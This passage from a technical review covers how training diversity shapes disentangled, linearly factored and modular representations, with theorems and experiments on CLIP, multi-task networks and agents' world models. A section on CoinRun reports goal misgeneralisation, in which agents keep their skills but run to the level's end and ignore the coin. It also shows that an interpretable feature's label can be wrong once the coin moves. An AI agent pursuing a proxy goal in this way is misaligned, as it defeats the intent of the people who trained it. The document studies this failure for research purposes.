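The middle phase matters most for interpretability because a probe could find both colour and shape perfectly while the network still misclassified many new combinations of them. The network had only made the two properties possible to separate, but a researcher who relied on the probe would conclude that it had learned them separately.

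A linearly factored representation makes new combinations easy to handle, because

blue circle = blue square + red circle − red square.

Uselis and colleagues prove that with such a representation, two combinations per value are enough to train a linear classifier that classifies every unseen combination correctly. With ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 combinations out of 100. The value vectors must span 2*n* − 1 dimensions, which is 19 in this case. The arrangement of the combinations also matters, and the proof pairs each colour with two neighbouring shapes so that all the values are linked in a single chain. If half the colours appeared only with half the shapes, and the other half only with the rest, no sum or difference would connect the two groups.

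The proof takes the representation as given. In the experiments, networks developed nearly linear structure only after seeing more than three-quarters of the combinations, which left few to predict. The result would be more useful for a model that had already learned the structure from other data. Uselis and colleagues looked for this structure in several pretrained models, including DINOv2 and CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They estimated the value vectors from two combinations per value and used them to classify the rest. In every dataset, the best model exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one factor, with CLIP strongest on colours and DINOv2 on shapes, but no model did well on everything. On the abstract shapes, a linear probe on CLIP trained on 93% of the combinations reached only 76% accuracy on the rest.

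### Why right angles help

In a follow-up, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) instead assume that linear classifiers trained on part of a grid work on all of it, and ask what the representation must be like. They also require stability, meaning that a classifier gives the same probabilities whichever permitted part of the grid it was trained on. For factors with two values each, they prove that the representation must be linearly factored and that changing one factor must move the activations at right angles to the movement caused by changing another.

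A linear classifier can fail on a combination missing from training if the directions for colour and shape are not at right angles. Suppose a blue square sits at (0, 0) in activation space, a red square at (2, 0), a blue circle at (1, 1) and a red circle at (3, 1). This arrangement is linearly factored, since turning blue into red always adds (2, 0) and turning a square into a circle always adds (1, 1), but the two directions are not at right angles. With enough training, gradient descent moves a linear colour classifier towards the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. If the red square is missing from training, the nearest points of opposite colours are the two circles, so the boundary is the vertical line halfway between them, at 2. The red square lies exactly on this line, so the classifier does not identify it as red. If the four points formed a rectangle, the boundary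 would be the same whichever corner was missing.

The proof covers two kinds of training set. One contains just over half of all combinations. The other contains a starting combination and, for each factor, one that differs from it only in that factor. With ten two-valued factors, the first kind has 513 of the 1,024 combinations and the second has 11. These examples train the classifier on a fixed representation, so the theorem doesn't show how many combinations a network needs to develop that representation.

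Uselis and colleagues also prove that linear classifiers can be right about every combination of factors only if the layer has at least as many dimensions as there are factors. This partly supports the sceptics' argument about capacity, because if broad data contain more independent factors than a layer has dimensions, the classifiers must get some combinations wrong. Superposition gets around this limit only because most combinations of features rarely occur.

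In models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, sums of value vectors explained a moderate share of the variation (*R*² of 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline). Directions for different factors were closer to right angles than in an untrained network, with an average cosine of about 0.1 instead of 0.32. Models with more linear structure were also more accurate on unseen combinations. But these models differ in many ways besides their data, so the survey doesn't show whether combination coverage caused the structure.

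### Separating objects in advance

Researchers can also build some of the separation into the model. Object-centric models represent a scene as a small set of vectors called slots, ideally with one object in each. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) compared these models with dense encoders, which produce one vector per image patch. For each type of representation, they trained a second network to answer questions about computer-generated scenes, then tested it on objects with new combinations of properties. In two of their three synthetic worlds, they varied whether the training set covered 80%, 40% or 20% of the possible objects while keeping it at 40,000 images.

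On CLEVRTex, a dataset of textured shapes, a large question-answering network using DINOv2 fell from 85.4% accuracy to 70.3% and then 55.4% as the objects became less varied. Object-centric versions helped most when the question-answering network was small, improving its accuracy by 5.6 to 12.3 points. With the larger network, they were 2.9 points worse at the highest diversity and roughly equal at the lowest. Built-in structure can therefore partly make up for missing combinations, but its advantage shrinks with more data, diversity and computing power.

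Variety usually helped more than quantity. Nearly all the models did at least as well with about 16,000 images from the most varied set as with 40,000 from the next most varied. But on another world, MOVi-C, variety made little difference with fewer than about 8,000 images, so a network may need a certain number of images before it can benefit from variety.

The 75% figure from two-factor grids doesn't carry over to richer worlds. In Super-CLEVR, a world of vehicles with many properties, 20% coverage made the task so easy that Kapl and colleagues had to reduce the levels to 10%, 5% and 1%. Even perfectly separated factors don't guarantee generalisation if the network that uses them has seen too few combinations. Kapl and colleagues also trained a question-answering network on a list of every object's true properties instead of an image representation. On new combinations in CLEVRTex, it scored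 almost 100% after the most varied training but at best about 80% after the least varied.

### Squares and diamonds

A linearly factored representation can still have neurons that respond to several factors. Dorrell and colleagues studied modularity, a stricter property that requires each neuron to depend on at most one factor. Their model is a linear autoencoder that turns factors *s* into neural activities *z* = *Ws* + *b* and must reconstruct the factors exactly. Activities can't be negative, and the network minimises its energy use, defined as the average of ‖*z*‖² plus a penalty on the size of the weights. These constraints come from biology, but ReLU functions and penalties on large weights have similar effects in artificial networks.

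Suppose two uncorrelated factors each range from −1 to 1 and average zero. Two neurons could encode them separately, with activities *s*₁ + 1 and *s*₂ + 1, where 1 is the smallest bias that prevents negative values. A single mixed neuron would instead have activity *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *b*. The mixed neuron's average squared activity is the sum of the factors' variances plus *b*². The separate neurons' total is the same sum of variances plus 1² + 1². The code with the smaller sum of squared biases therefore has the lower average squared activity.

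If the factors fill a square, both can equal −1 at once, so the mixed neuron needs a bias of 2. If they fill a diamond of the same width, where |*s*₁| + |*s*₂| is at most 1, their sum never falls below −1, so a bias of 1 is enough.

| Joint range of the factors | Squared bias, mixed neuron | Squared biases, separate neurons | Cheaper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 2² = 4 | 1² + 1² = 2 | Separate |
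| Diamond | 1² = 1 | 1² + 1² = 2 | Mixed |

A single mixed neuron can't recover both factors, but a complete mixed code could use (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2 and (*s*₁ − *s*₂)/√2, each with its own bias. The two squared biases add up to the same totals, 4 in the square and 1 in the diamond.

Dorrell and colleagues derive the exact condition for any number of factors. Suppose each factor has an average of zero and a sign chosen so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. The best representation is modular if and only if every weighting *w* that mixes factors satisfies

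(min *w*·*s*)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ⟨*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ⟩ > Σᵢ *w*ᵢ²(min *s*ᵢ)²,

where the minima are over the dataset and ⟨ ⟩ denotes an average. The first term is the mixed neuron's squared bias, the second accounts for correlations, and the right-hand side is the total for separate neurons.

In geometric terms, the representation of the two uncorrelated factors above is modular if a rubber band stretched around all the data points encloses a circle of radius 1. The square encloses this circle, but the diamond's sides cut through it. Trimming the square's corners to make a regular octagon removes 17% of its area and leaves the sides just touching the circle, so any further trimming would make mixing the factors more efficient than separating them. Correlations stretch the circle into an ellipse, but the ellipse fits inside the square however strong they are. Even strongly correlated factors therefore get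 separate neurons if all four combinations of their extreme values occur.

Unlike the auxiliary-variable theorems, this result requires neither independent factors nor labelled environments. But the model receives the factors directly, so it doesn't have to unmix them from pixels.

### Removing the corners

The theory covers linear networks, but Dorrell and colleagues found the same tendencies in nonlinear ones. In one experiment, a small ReLU network saw images with a single lit pixel. It had to report which of nine regions contained the pixel and which of nine positions it occupied within that region, giving 81 combinations. When training included all of them, separate groups of neurons represented region and position. Removing several combinations from one corner of the region-by-position grid produced neurons that represented both, but removing just one did not. Removing combinations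 along the diagonal didn't cause this mixing either. Showing the diagonal combinations more often caused less mixing than a corner removal that made region and position equally dependent.

An autoencoder with three factors behaved similarly. So did a network trained on 12,288 realistic images that varied in six factors, with a method that restricts each latent variable to a few values. The effect is therefore less likely to be specific to the simple pixel task.

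The training constraints mattered as well as the data. Without the limits on energy and negative activity, neurons in the pixel task mixed the two factors even when the data included every combination. Full coverage therefore wasn't enough, which is a problem for the "if" half of the diversity hypothesis, at least for individual neurons.

The extreme combinations must also occur often enough to be worth representing. Dorrell and colleagues used a dataset of only the four corners of a square and gave one corner a probability of 1%. The representation was modular when reconstruction errors were penalized heavily. With a lighter penalty, the network made errors on the rare corner and mixed the factors, which used less energy. In another experiment, recurrent networks tracked their own position and their displacement from a reward as they moved through rooms. Separate neurons encoded the two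 as long as rewards were placed at random in some rooms, and neurons mixed them only when every room used the same fixed reward locations.

Some neurons may appear to mix factors only because the observer has overlooked a correlated one. Dorrell and colleagues trained a recurrent network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron represented one object. When they analysed the neurons as if they knew about only two of the objects, the neurons for the third seemed to respond to both. Broad natural data have many correlated factors that nobody has listed, so researchers could easily overestimate how mixed a network's neurons are.

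### Most combinations or only the extreme ones

The classifier experiments seem to require most combinations of factor values, while the range theorem requires only enough of the extreme ones. This is partly because the factors differ. Size has a smallest and a largest value, but digits and animal species have no natural order. If a network treats each species as a separate category, every species is an extreme value, so having all the extreme combinations means having every combination. In that case, the two requirements are similar.

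For ordered factors, the grid design can't distinguish between the accounts. It pairs the first value of one factor with the first *k* values of the other, the second value with the *k* values starting from the second, and so on, wrapping around at the end. One corner therefore stays empty until the grid is full, and the gap around it shrinks as coverage rises.

We can apply Dorrell and colleagues' condition to this layout by treating both factors as ten evenly spaced numbers. For a neuron that represents the difference between the factors, the condition fails at seven combinations per value and holds at eight. The change from mixed to modular neurons would therefore come between 70% and 80% coverage, close to the 75% at which Uselis and colleagues saw linear structure. This could be a coincidence, since several of the factors Uselis and colleagues used are unordered. They also measured sums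 of vectors in a ResNet rather than modular neurons under an energy limit. But the similarity means the 75% threshold isn't clear evidence that networks need most combinations.

An experiment could test whether coverage or corners matter more by varying them independently, using two ordered factors such as size and brightness with ten values each. One training set could contain only the 36 combinations around the edge of the grid, which include all four corners and every value of both factors. Another could contain the 84 combinations outside a four-by-four block at one corner, minus a few interior combinations held out for testing. Researchers would train identical networks on the same number of images from each set, with and without limits on energy use. If corners matter most, the networks trained on the edge combinations should have more modular neurons. If coverage matters most, those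 trained on the larger set should have a more linear representation and higher accuracy on the held-out interior combinations. The edge set could also produce more modular neurons while the larger set produces higher accuracy, which would mean that different kinds of diversity produce different kinds of structure.

### What web-scale image collections cover

Uselis and colleagues found that most possible noun-adjective pairings never occur in LAION-400M. Web captions also describe few properties at a time. *ConceptMix* (2024) sampled 1,000 captions from a larger LAION collection and checked them for eight categories, such as colour, number, shape and texture. On average a caption mentioned 2.75 of the eight, and none mentioned more than six. The images may show more properties than the captions mention, but a model trained to match images with captions gains less from representing the unmentioned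 ones.

These gaps seem to affect what models recognise. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, counted how often each pair of 21,718 common words shared a caption in LAION-400M. There are about 236 million such pairs, more than half the number of captions in the dataset. To keep rare words from distorting the results, they compared each pair's frequency with what would be expected if the two words occurred independently. They then generated 200,000 images of paired objects and tested whether CLIP could identify one of them. Accuracy was 14 points higher for the most strongly associated 5% of pairs than for the least associated 5%. With a much larger CLIP model, the difference shrank only slightly, from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

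An image generator might draw unusual pairs badly, so Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of other objects into real photographs, and the gap was still 10 points. Training CLIP further on such edited photographs reduced the gap to 1 point for new edits but helped little on the generated images. The model had apparently adapted to one kind of unusual image without learning to recognise objects independently of the things they usually appear with.

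Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*. They tested how well CLIP models match real photographs with captions, and looked separately at examples whose combination of objects never occurred in training. These made up 17–44% of the examples when the models searched for an image and 89–98% when they searched for a caption. The models did almost as well on these examples as on those with familiar combinations. How well the models did depended mainly on how often each object had appeared in training, which Wiedemer and colleagues take as a sign that CLIP represents objects independently.

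The two findings can be reconciled because the studies used different tests. Wiedemer and colleagues counted a combination as new if no training example contained all of its objects, so a photograph of a dog, a kite, a bench and a bicycle could count as new even if each pair had appeared together thousands of times. Their matching task also counted a result as correct if it was among the model's top ten, so recognising most of the objects could be enough. Qu and Xie tested pairs directly, and the model had to name one object despite the distraction of another. CLIP's representation therefore seems to separate familiar objects well enough to find a picture, but not well enough to recognise one regardless of what usually appears beside it.

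Word counts don't show whether a collection covers the extremes of continuous factors such as size and brightness. Some combinations of extremes don't exist in nature. No animal is as large as an elephant and as light as a mouse, for example, so on the range theory a network might mix size and weight however many photographs it was trained on. Synthetic images could fill some of these gaps, but only if their designers choose the right combinations. The synthetic collection SynthCI-30M was designed to cover diverse combinations, yet it lacked more of Wiedemer and colleagues' test combinations than the real-world collections did.

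## Whether varied tasks and worlds are enough for agents

Most of the theorems about varied environments need environment labels, but an agent that plays a game or follows instructions usually gets tasks without these labels. According to several other theorems, an agent must learn something about the factors behind its observations to succeed at enough tasks or in enough different worlds. But these theorems don't show that ordinary training leads to such success. Agents trained on many different game levels have failed when researchers moved one object that had always been in the same place.

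### How tasks can stand in for environment labels

In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel study a network that answers many yes-or-no questions about one input. The input is generated from a point *z*, whose *D* coordinates are the latent factors. At each time step, the network receives a noisy copy of *z* that has been transformed by an unknown function. The function can be nonlinear, as when factors are turned into pixels, but it must map different points to different observations. In each task, the network must decide whether *z* is on a given side of a flat boundary, that is, whether *c*·*z* > *b*. The network is an optimal classifier if, for every task, it gives the correct probability of "yes" based on everything it has received so far.

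By the theorem, an optimal classifier must encode the best available estimate of *z* if there is some noise and the boundaries face in enough different directions to span all *D* dimensions, which takes at least *D* tasks.

The proof treats each probability as a distance. Suppose the factors are redness *r* and width *w*, both measured from their averages, and the network's observations so far give an estimate of (*r*, *w*) with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction. The first task is to judge whether *r* > 0, and the network gives a probability of 84%. On a bell curve, that is one standard deviation, so the estimate of *r* must be 0.1. The second task is to judge whether 0.6*r* + 0.8*w* > 0, and the network gives 97.7%, which is two standard deviations. So 0.6*r* + 0.8*w* = 0.2, and the estimate of *w* must be 0.175. The two probabilities determine the estimated point, just as distances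 from two walls determine a position in a room. If the second task had been to judge whether *r* > 0.05, its probability would have depended only on redness, leaving width unknown. Such a task doesn't help, and neither does an extra environment that changes only a factor that has already changed.

For any number of tasks, the estimate is

*ẑ* = (*C*ᵀ*C*)⁻¹*C*ᵀ[(σ/√*t*) Φ⁻¹(*y*) + *b*],

where the rows of *C* are the directions the boundaries face, scaled to length 1, σ is the size of the noise, *t* is the number of time steps and *y* lists the network's probabilities. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

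Without noise, an optimal classifier would always answer 0% or 100%, which shows which side of the boundary a point is on but not how far away it is. Noise makes the answer less certain for points near the boundary, so the answer also reflects distance. Vafidis and colleagues found that extra noise in training helped networks represent the factors in a way that generalised. Networks trained on 3 tasks with more noise did as well as networks trained on 12 tasks with less, even though their training accuracy fell to the low 90s.

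The estimate is also approximately a linear function of the network's activations. Networks usually compute a probability by passing a weighted sum of activations through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that closely resembles Φ, so applying Φ⁻¹ to the probability roughly recovers the weighted sum. This argument applies only to the layer that feeds the outputs, so earlier layers could represent the factors differently.

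When tasks far outnumber factors and have random boundaries, the directions for different factors approach right angles. Each direction is in effect a list of how much its factor matters to each task, and two long random lists are nearly perpendicular. Real networks are not optimal, but if their errors are independent and average zero, the error in the estimated position shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of tasks.

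### What trained networks do

Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which update their activations at each time step, on tasks with two factors. They fitted a linear decoder to the activations for three quarters of the factor space and tested it on the remaining quarter. The median *R*² across five networks was 0.96, compared with 0.97 when the decoder had seen the whole space. Small transformers with the GPT-2 architecture did better, generalising almost perfectly and encoding the factors in directions nearly at right angles to each other when there were as many tasks as factors. Recurrent networks needed many more tasks to reach right angles. With fewer tasks than factors, the networks generalised badly.

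Single neurons in both kinds of network responded to both factors. The tasks therefore produced a representation in which a linear probe can find the factors, but the representation was not modular.

The result is also weaker than the word "disentangled" suggests, because random tasks recover the space of factors but not the directions of its axes. Suppose we describe the same shapes by two blends of redness and width, at right angles to each other. Every flat boundary is still flat and the noise is still the same in every direction, so the same network would also count as having disentangled the blends. Random tasks therefore give linear rather than component-wise identifiability. The theorems about environments have the same limit when the factors are Gaussian and only their means change.

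Tasks that each depend on few factors could remove this ambiguity. A task about redness alone depends on one factor in the original description but on both blends in the alternative, so a preference for using few features per task would favour the original description. Vafidis and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Lachapelle and colleagues that training on such tasks separates the factors if the training also favours predictors that use few features.

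Johnston and Fusi (2023), whose work Vafidis and colleagues set out to extend, trained feedforward networks on many tasks without noise and found linear representations that generalised. So the guarantee requires noise, but such representations can sometimes form without it. It may matter more that the tasks apply at the same time. Vafidis and colleagues think that networks that perform one task at a time, depending on context, typically don't disentangle the factors because the tasks don't constrain the representation together. Many agents work this way, pursuing one goal and then another.

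The evidence from images is less precise but supports the same conclusion. In *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021) used three image collections with known factors. For each collection, they created ten tasks by feeding the true factors into ten networks with random weights and using the outputs as the answers. They then trained one encoder on all ten tasks, with a separate small network on top for each task. On four standard measures of disentanglement, these shared encoders nearly always scored higher than untrained encoders and encoders trained on one task. Another network could also rebuild recognisable images from a shared encoder's output, but not from a single-task encoder's.

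These measures depend on how factors line up with individual coordinates, so varied nonlinear tasks may do more to determine the axes than random flat boundaries do. But a higher score doesn't mean that the factors were fully separated. Maziarka and colleagues also trained on the tasks starting from representations designed to be disentangled, and found no consistent benefit. So even if varied tasks encourage disentanglement, it's unclear whether disentanglement helps the network.

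### Robust agents and causal models

An agent can also face one task in many worlds. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a decision under many distribution shifts, each of which is an intervention on the variables in its environment. The agent's regret is how far its expected reward falls short of the best possible. They prove that if regret is zero under all these shifts, the agent's decisions almost always determine the complete causal graph, and all the probabilities, for the variables that influence its reward, including variables the agent never observes.

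The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a machine makes red shapes 80% of the time, and an agent earns 1 for correctly guessing whether a shape is red and 0 otherwise. A researcher announces that each shape will be left alone with probability *q* and otherwise painted blue. The chance of red is then 0.8*q*, so the best guess changes from red to blue when *q* falls below 0.625. By seeing the agent switch at 0.625, the researcher can calculate the machine's rate of red shapes, 0.5/0.625 = 0.8, without examining the machine. The researcher then repeats the procedure with every shape forced to be large, and again with every shape forced to be small. If the switching point differs, size affects colour.

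An imperfect agent gives a less exact estimate. If its regret can be as high as 0.05, it may switch anywhere between *q* = 0.59 and *q* = 0.66, so the estimate could be from 0.76 to 0.84. Richens and Everitt prove that such errors grow in proportion to regret when regret is small, and that weak causal links may go undetected. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

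In the theorem, the agent knows which shift has occurred, which amounts to having an environment label. But competence across worlds can, in one sense, substitute for the label, because the result also covers agents that do well without it. Such agents could receive the label and ignore it.

Data on size and colour from a single unchanging world generally can't show which affects the other. When they can't, no training method can, without further assumptions, produce an agent that copes with changes to both. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine. So any agent robust enough to meet the theorem's conditions must have had varied training data, or something that could replace that variety.

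The conditions are also demanding. The agent must be robust to interventions on every variable in its environment, and its decision must not affect the variables that determine its reward. Richens and Everitt expect that the second condition can be relaxed, and that agents robust to fewer interventions would still reveal part of the causal graph.

### General agents and their world models

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) replaced varied worlds with varied goals in a single world. That world has a finite number of states, the agent can observe and reach all of them, and each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. A world model here means an estimate of those probabilities. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as fetching a key and then opening a door, or a choice between several such sequences.

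Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with unknown probability *p*. A researcher tells the agent to pull the lever 100 times and lets it choose whether its goal is for the door to open at most *k* times or more than *k* times. The agent has to indicate its choice with its first action. A good agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve, so as the researcher raises *k*, the choice changes near 100*p*. If it changes at 70, *p* is about 0.7.

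The theorem bounds the error of such estimates by

√[2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))],

where *n* is the greatest number of sub-goals in a sequence and δ is the largest relative shortfall from the best possible success rate. For *p* = 0.7, *n* = 101 and δ = 0.5, the bound is about 0.09. Even an agent that succeeds only half as often as it could must therefore contain fairly accurate probabilities if it can pursue long goals. But an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can be optimal without containing any information about them.

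Richens and colleagues tested a version of the procedure in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on more data could handle longer goals, and the world models recovered from them were more accurate. This was true even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The proof requires the agent to do well on only about *n* carefully chosen goals, so having the right goals matters more than having a large variety, much as tasks help only if their boundaries face in different directions.

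The original theorem covered only agents that act deterministically and observe everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that act partly at random and observe only part of their world. The paper also proves a version that requires the agent to succeed at far fewer goals.

### A model in the behaviour, not in the features

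Researchers use "world model" for different things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators, learned simulators and models that predict how an environment changes, among others. Vafidis and colleagues use the term for a representation that separates latent factors, and Richens and colleagues use it for a set of probabilities that can be calculated from an agent's choices.

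These last two meanings have different consequences for interpretability. A lookup table listing the right action for every goal and situation would meet the conditions of the 2025 theorem, so it would contain an accurate world model, but it would have no internal features. A neural network could also spread the same information across its neurons in a way that no probe or sparse autoencoder would reveal. Richens and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't show whether an agent uses the model, for example to plan.

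The researcher also has to supply the variables, because asking how often the lever opens the door requires first dividing the world into levers, doors and states. The theorems determine how these variables are related, but not whether the agent represents them separately. So, unlike nonlinear ICA, they can't be used to find the factors in raw observations.

On the other hand, researchers can extract this kind of model without access to the network's activations. Richens and colleagues point out that when a probe succeeds, it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the agent, the probe or both. Their own procedure avoids this problem because it has no trained component. It could give people a readable account of what a capable agent has learned about its world, even if the agent's features remained unreadable. Such an account would not support the diversity hypothesis, which is about the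 features.

### The coin and the end of the level

Highly varied levels were not enough to teach agents the intended goal in the game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on randomly generated levels that, as is usual in CoinRun, always had the coin at the right-hand end. When they tested the agents on levels with the coin in random places, the agents still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal.

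Success rates alone can hide the problem. In a similar experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, which suggests the trained agent mostly ran into it by accident.

More levels of the same kind would not have helped, because "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earn the same reward in all of them. Langosco and colleagues conclude that "diversity of a different sort is needed". Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failures. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coin over the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find it anywhere. The problem was harder to fix in a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. The cheese had to appear over quite a large area before agents stopped relying on its usual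 location.

These results are consistent with the theorem about robust agents. An agent that ignores a displaced coin has high regret under that shift, so the theorem doesn't imply that it has learned what the coin does. Varied training can even make this failure more likely. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent needs robust skills to competently pursue a wrong goal in new situations, and that it needs diverse training to acquire those skills.

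The network's two outputs also failed in different ways. Its value function fitted the goal "reach the wall". It was highest when the agent was next to the wall at the end of the level, and in 950 test images a visible coin made no significant difference to it. But the agent's actions fitted the goal "move right". When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases.

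### What happened to the coin feature

These findings are in tension with the original CoinRun study, which found an interpretable coin feature that contributed to the value function. Langosco's team ran that study's network on levels with displaced coins, and it too ran past the coins. When they repeated the interpretability analysis on such levels, the coin generally no longer raised the value function, and no feature seemed to detect coins independently of their surroundings. Some features responded to coins together with buzzsaws or coloured ground.

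Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end, but questioned parts of this analysis. The new levels came from a later version of the game that looks slightly different, so they differed more from the training levels than the team realised. The team had also used the displaced-coin levels both to select the most important directions and to measure their contributions, so they might have missed a coin feature that still contributed weakly to the value function. Hilton suggested selecting the directions on ordinary levels instead. If the feature did contribute less, he expected this was partly because it was less active and partly because later layers gave it less weight.

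Nobody appears to have published the test Hilton suggested, so it isn't clear how much of the coin feature survived. A simpler problem with the label is that, in ordinary levels, a detector for coins and a detector for "coin beside the end wall" would be active in the same frames. Raters would find either one easy to understand, and both would seem to contribute sensibly to the value function. So a feature can pass the tests in the original study and still have a label that is wrong when the coin moves.

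*Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (2024) found a similar mismatch in other games. Zhang, Lieffers and colleagues trained agents on randomly generated levels and added a module that sorted the agents' internal states into eight clusters. Fifteen people watched clips from each cluster and rated their agreement with statements such as that the clips consistently showed the same skill. Average ratings were between 4.1 and 4.5 out of 5. But in one game, Ninja, where the agent has to reach a mushroom at the right-hand end of the level, the cluster for approaching the mushroom depended on the wall at that end. When the wall was visible but the mushroom wasn't, the agent went back and forth on a ledge for a long time.

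The ratings are only weak evidence that training on varied levels makes an agent's states interpretable. The added module itself encouraged tighter clusters, and Zhang and colleagues didn't report results for agents trained on few levels. But the Ninja example shows again that a sensible description of an agent's behaviour can be wrong about what triggers that behaviour.

### Varied routes and varied games

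Sequence models allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can change the training sequences while keeping the underlying world the same. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions through Manhattan, such as "east, north, north". Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One training set contained only shortest paths, another contained shortest paths calculated after randomly changing street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third contained random walks.

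All three models predicted a legal next turn almost 100% of the time, and linear probes could usually identify the current intersection from their activations. But a model can predict legal moves without tracking the current state. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

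They therefore designed two stricter tests. In the compression test, two routes lead to the same intersection, with the same destination, and a model passes if it allows the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the routes lead to different places, and the score is the share of the differences in legal continuations that the model detects. They also forced the models off their routes with random detours.

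| Training routes | Training sequences | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction | Valid journeys with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 31 million | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

Random walks clearly gave the best results, but that training set was also the largest. Data volume is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The traffic set had more than ten times as many sequences as the plain shortest paths, and Vafa and colleagues trained a much larger model on it, yet the results were hardly better than with shortest paths and in some cases worse. The random-walk model was the same size as the traffic model, and its training set was only about three times as large. The most plausible reason it did better is that random walks include turns no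 sensible driver would make, so they include examples of what happens after a wrong turn.

The random-walk model still had a flawed map. It failed the compression test for half the states, and when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from the directions it generated, some streets had impossible orientations or had to cross over others. The shortest-path model shows that probe accuracy can be misleading. A probe identified the right intersection from its activations 91% of the time, but the model usually didn't treat two routes to the same place as equivalent.

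Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello. Two existing models, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games, did similarly on the older tests, but only the model trained on synthetic games did well on compression and distinction. It also played almost perfectly legal games after forced detours, while the championship model failed immediately. Varied games were better than skilled games for learning the rules, because strong players avoid most legal moves and so rarely reach the positions that bad moves produce.

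Even so, the best Othello models may track the board with many narrow rules, like the Othello network that Kumar and colleagues cite. Vafa and colleagues' tests wouldn't reveal this, because they examine only a model's outputs.

### When more variety makes features worse

Few studies vary the diversity of an agent's environment and then examine the agent's internal features. One that does is *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2025), in which de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues trained agents to solve a puzzle by sliding eight picture tiles into place. They drew the pictures from pools of 1 to 100 photographs and kept the rules the same. They then tested how accurately a probe could read the arrangement of the tiles from an agent's activations.

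Training on larger pools of photographs lowered the probe's accuracy. For one standard algorithm, it fell only slightly, from 100% with one photograph to 97.6% with five. For a more elaborate variant, it fell from 94.3% with five photographs to 75.5% with ten. Agents whose probes were less accurate took longer to learn. On new photographs, agents almost never solved the puzzle, even after training on 100.

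One hundred photographs may be too few to test the diversity hypothesis, so this result is weaker evidence against it than it first appears. CoinRun ratings didn't improve between 100 and 1,000 levels either, and only rose clearly at 3,000. The puzzle agents may have memorised the pictures, with each new one using up more of their capacity. They also had at most 10 million training steps, compared with about 2 billion for the original CoinRun agent.

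De Oliveira and colleagues tried pools of 10,000 to 20,000 pictures with their most robust algorithm, but the agents failed to learn a useful strategy. Nearly every observation was new, and the reward gave too little guidance for the agents to learn to see and play at the same time. Networks pretrained on other images learned slightly faster with small pools, but this advantage had almost disappeared once the pool reached ten pictures.

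## Whether language-model training meets the conditions of the theorems

Language models learn from text without environment labels, and the nonlinear ICA theorems don't cover discrete data such as words. Another group of theorems avoids both problems by comparing trained models with one another instead of with the process that produced the data. These theorems give linear identifiability, but connecting the models' representations with human concepts requires much stronger assumptions.

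### Two models with identical predictions

A language model turns the text so far, *x*, into a vector *f*(*x*) with *M* entries, which is the output of its last layer. It also stores a vector *g*(*y*) for every token *y* in its vocabulary. The product *f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*) is the token's score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*)) / Σᵥ exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*v*)),

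where *v* runs over the whole vocabulary. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, used this form to compare two models. Choose a reference token *y*₀ and divide the probability of *y* by that of *y*₀. The denominators cancel, which leaves

log [*p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*(*y*₀ | *x*)] = *f*(*x*)·[*g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀)].

If a second model, with vectors *f*′ and *g*′, gives the same probabilities, then

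*f*(*x*)·[*g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀)] = *f*′(*x*)·[*g*′(*y*) − *g*′(*y*₀)].

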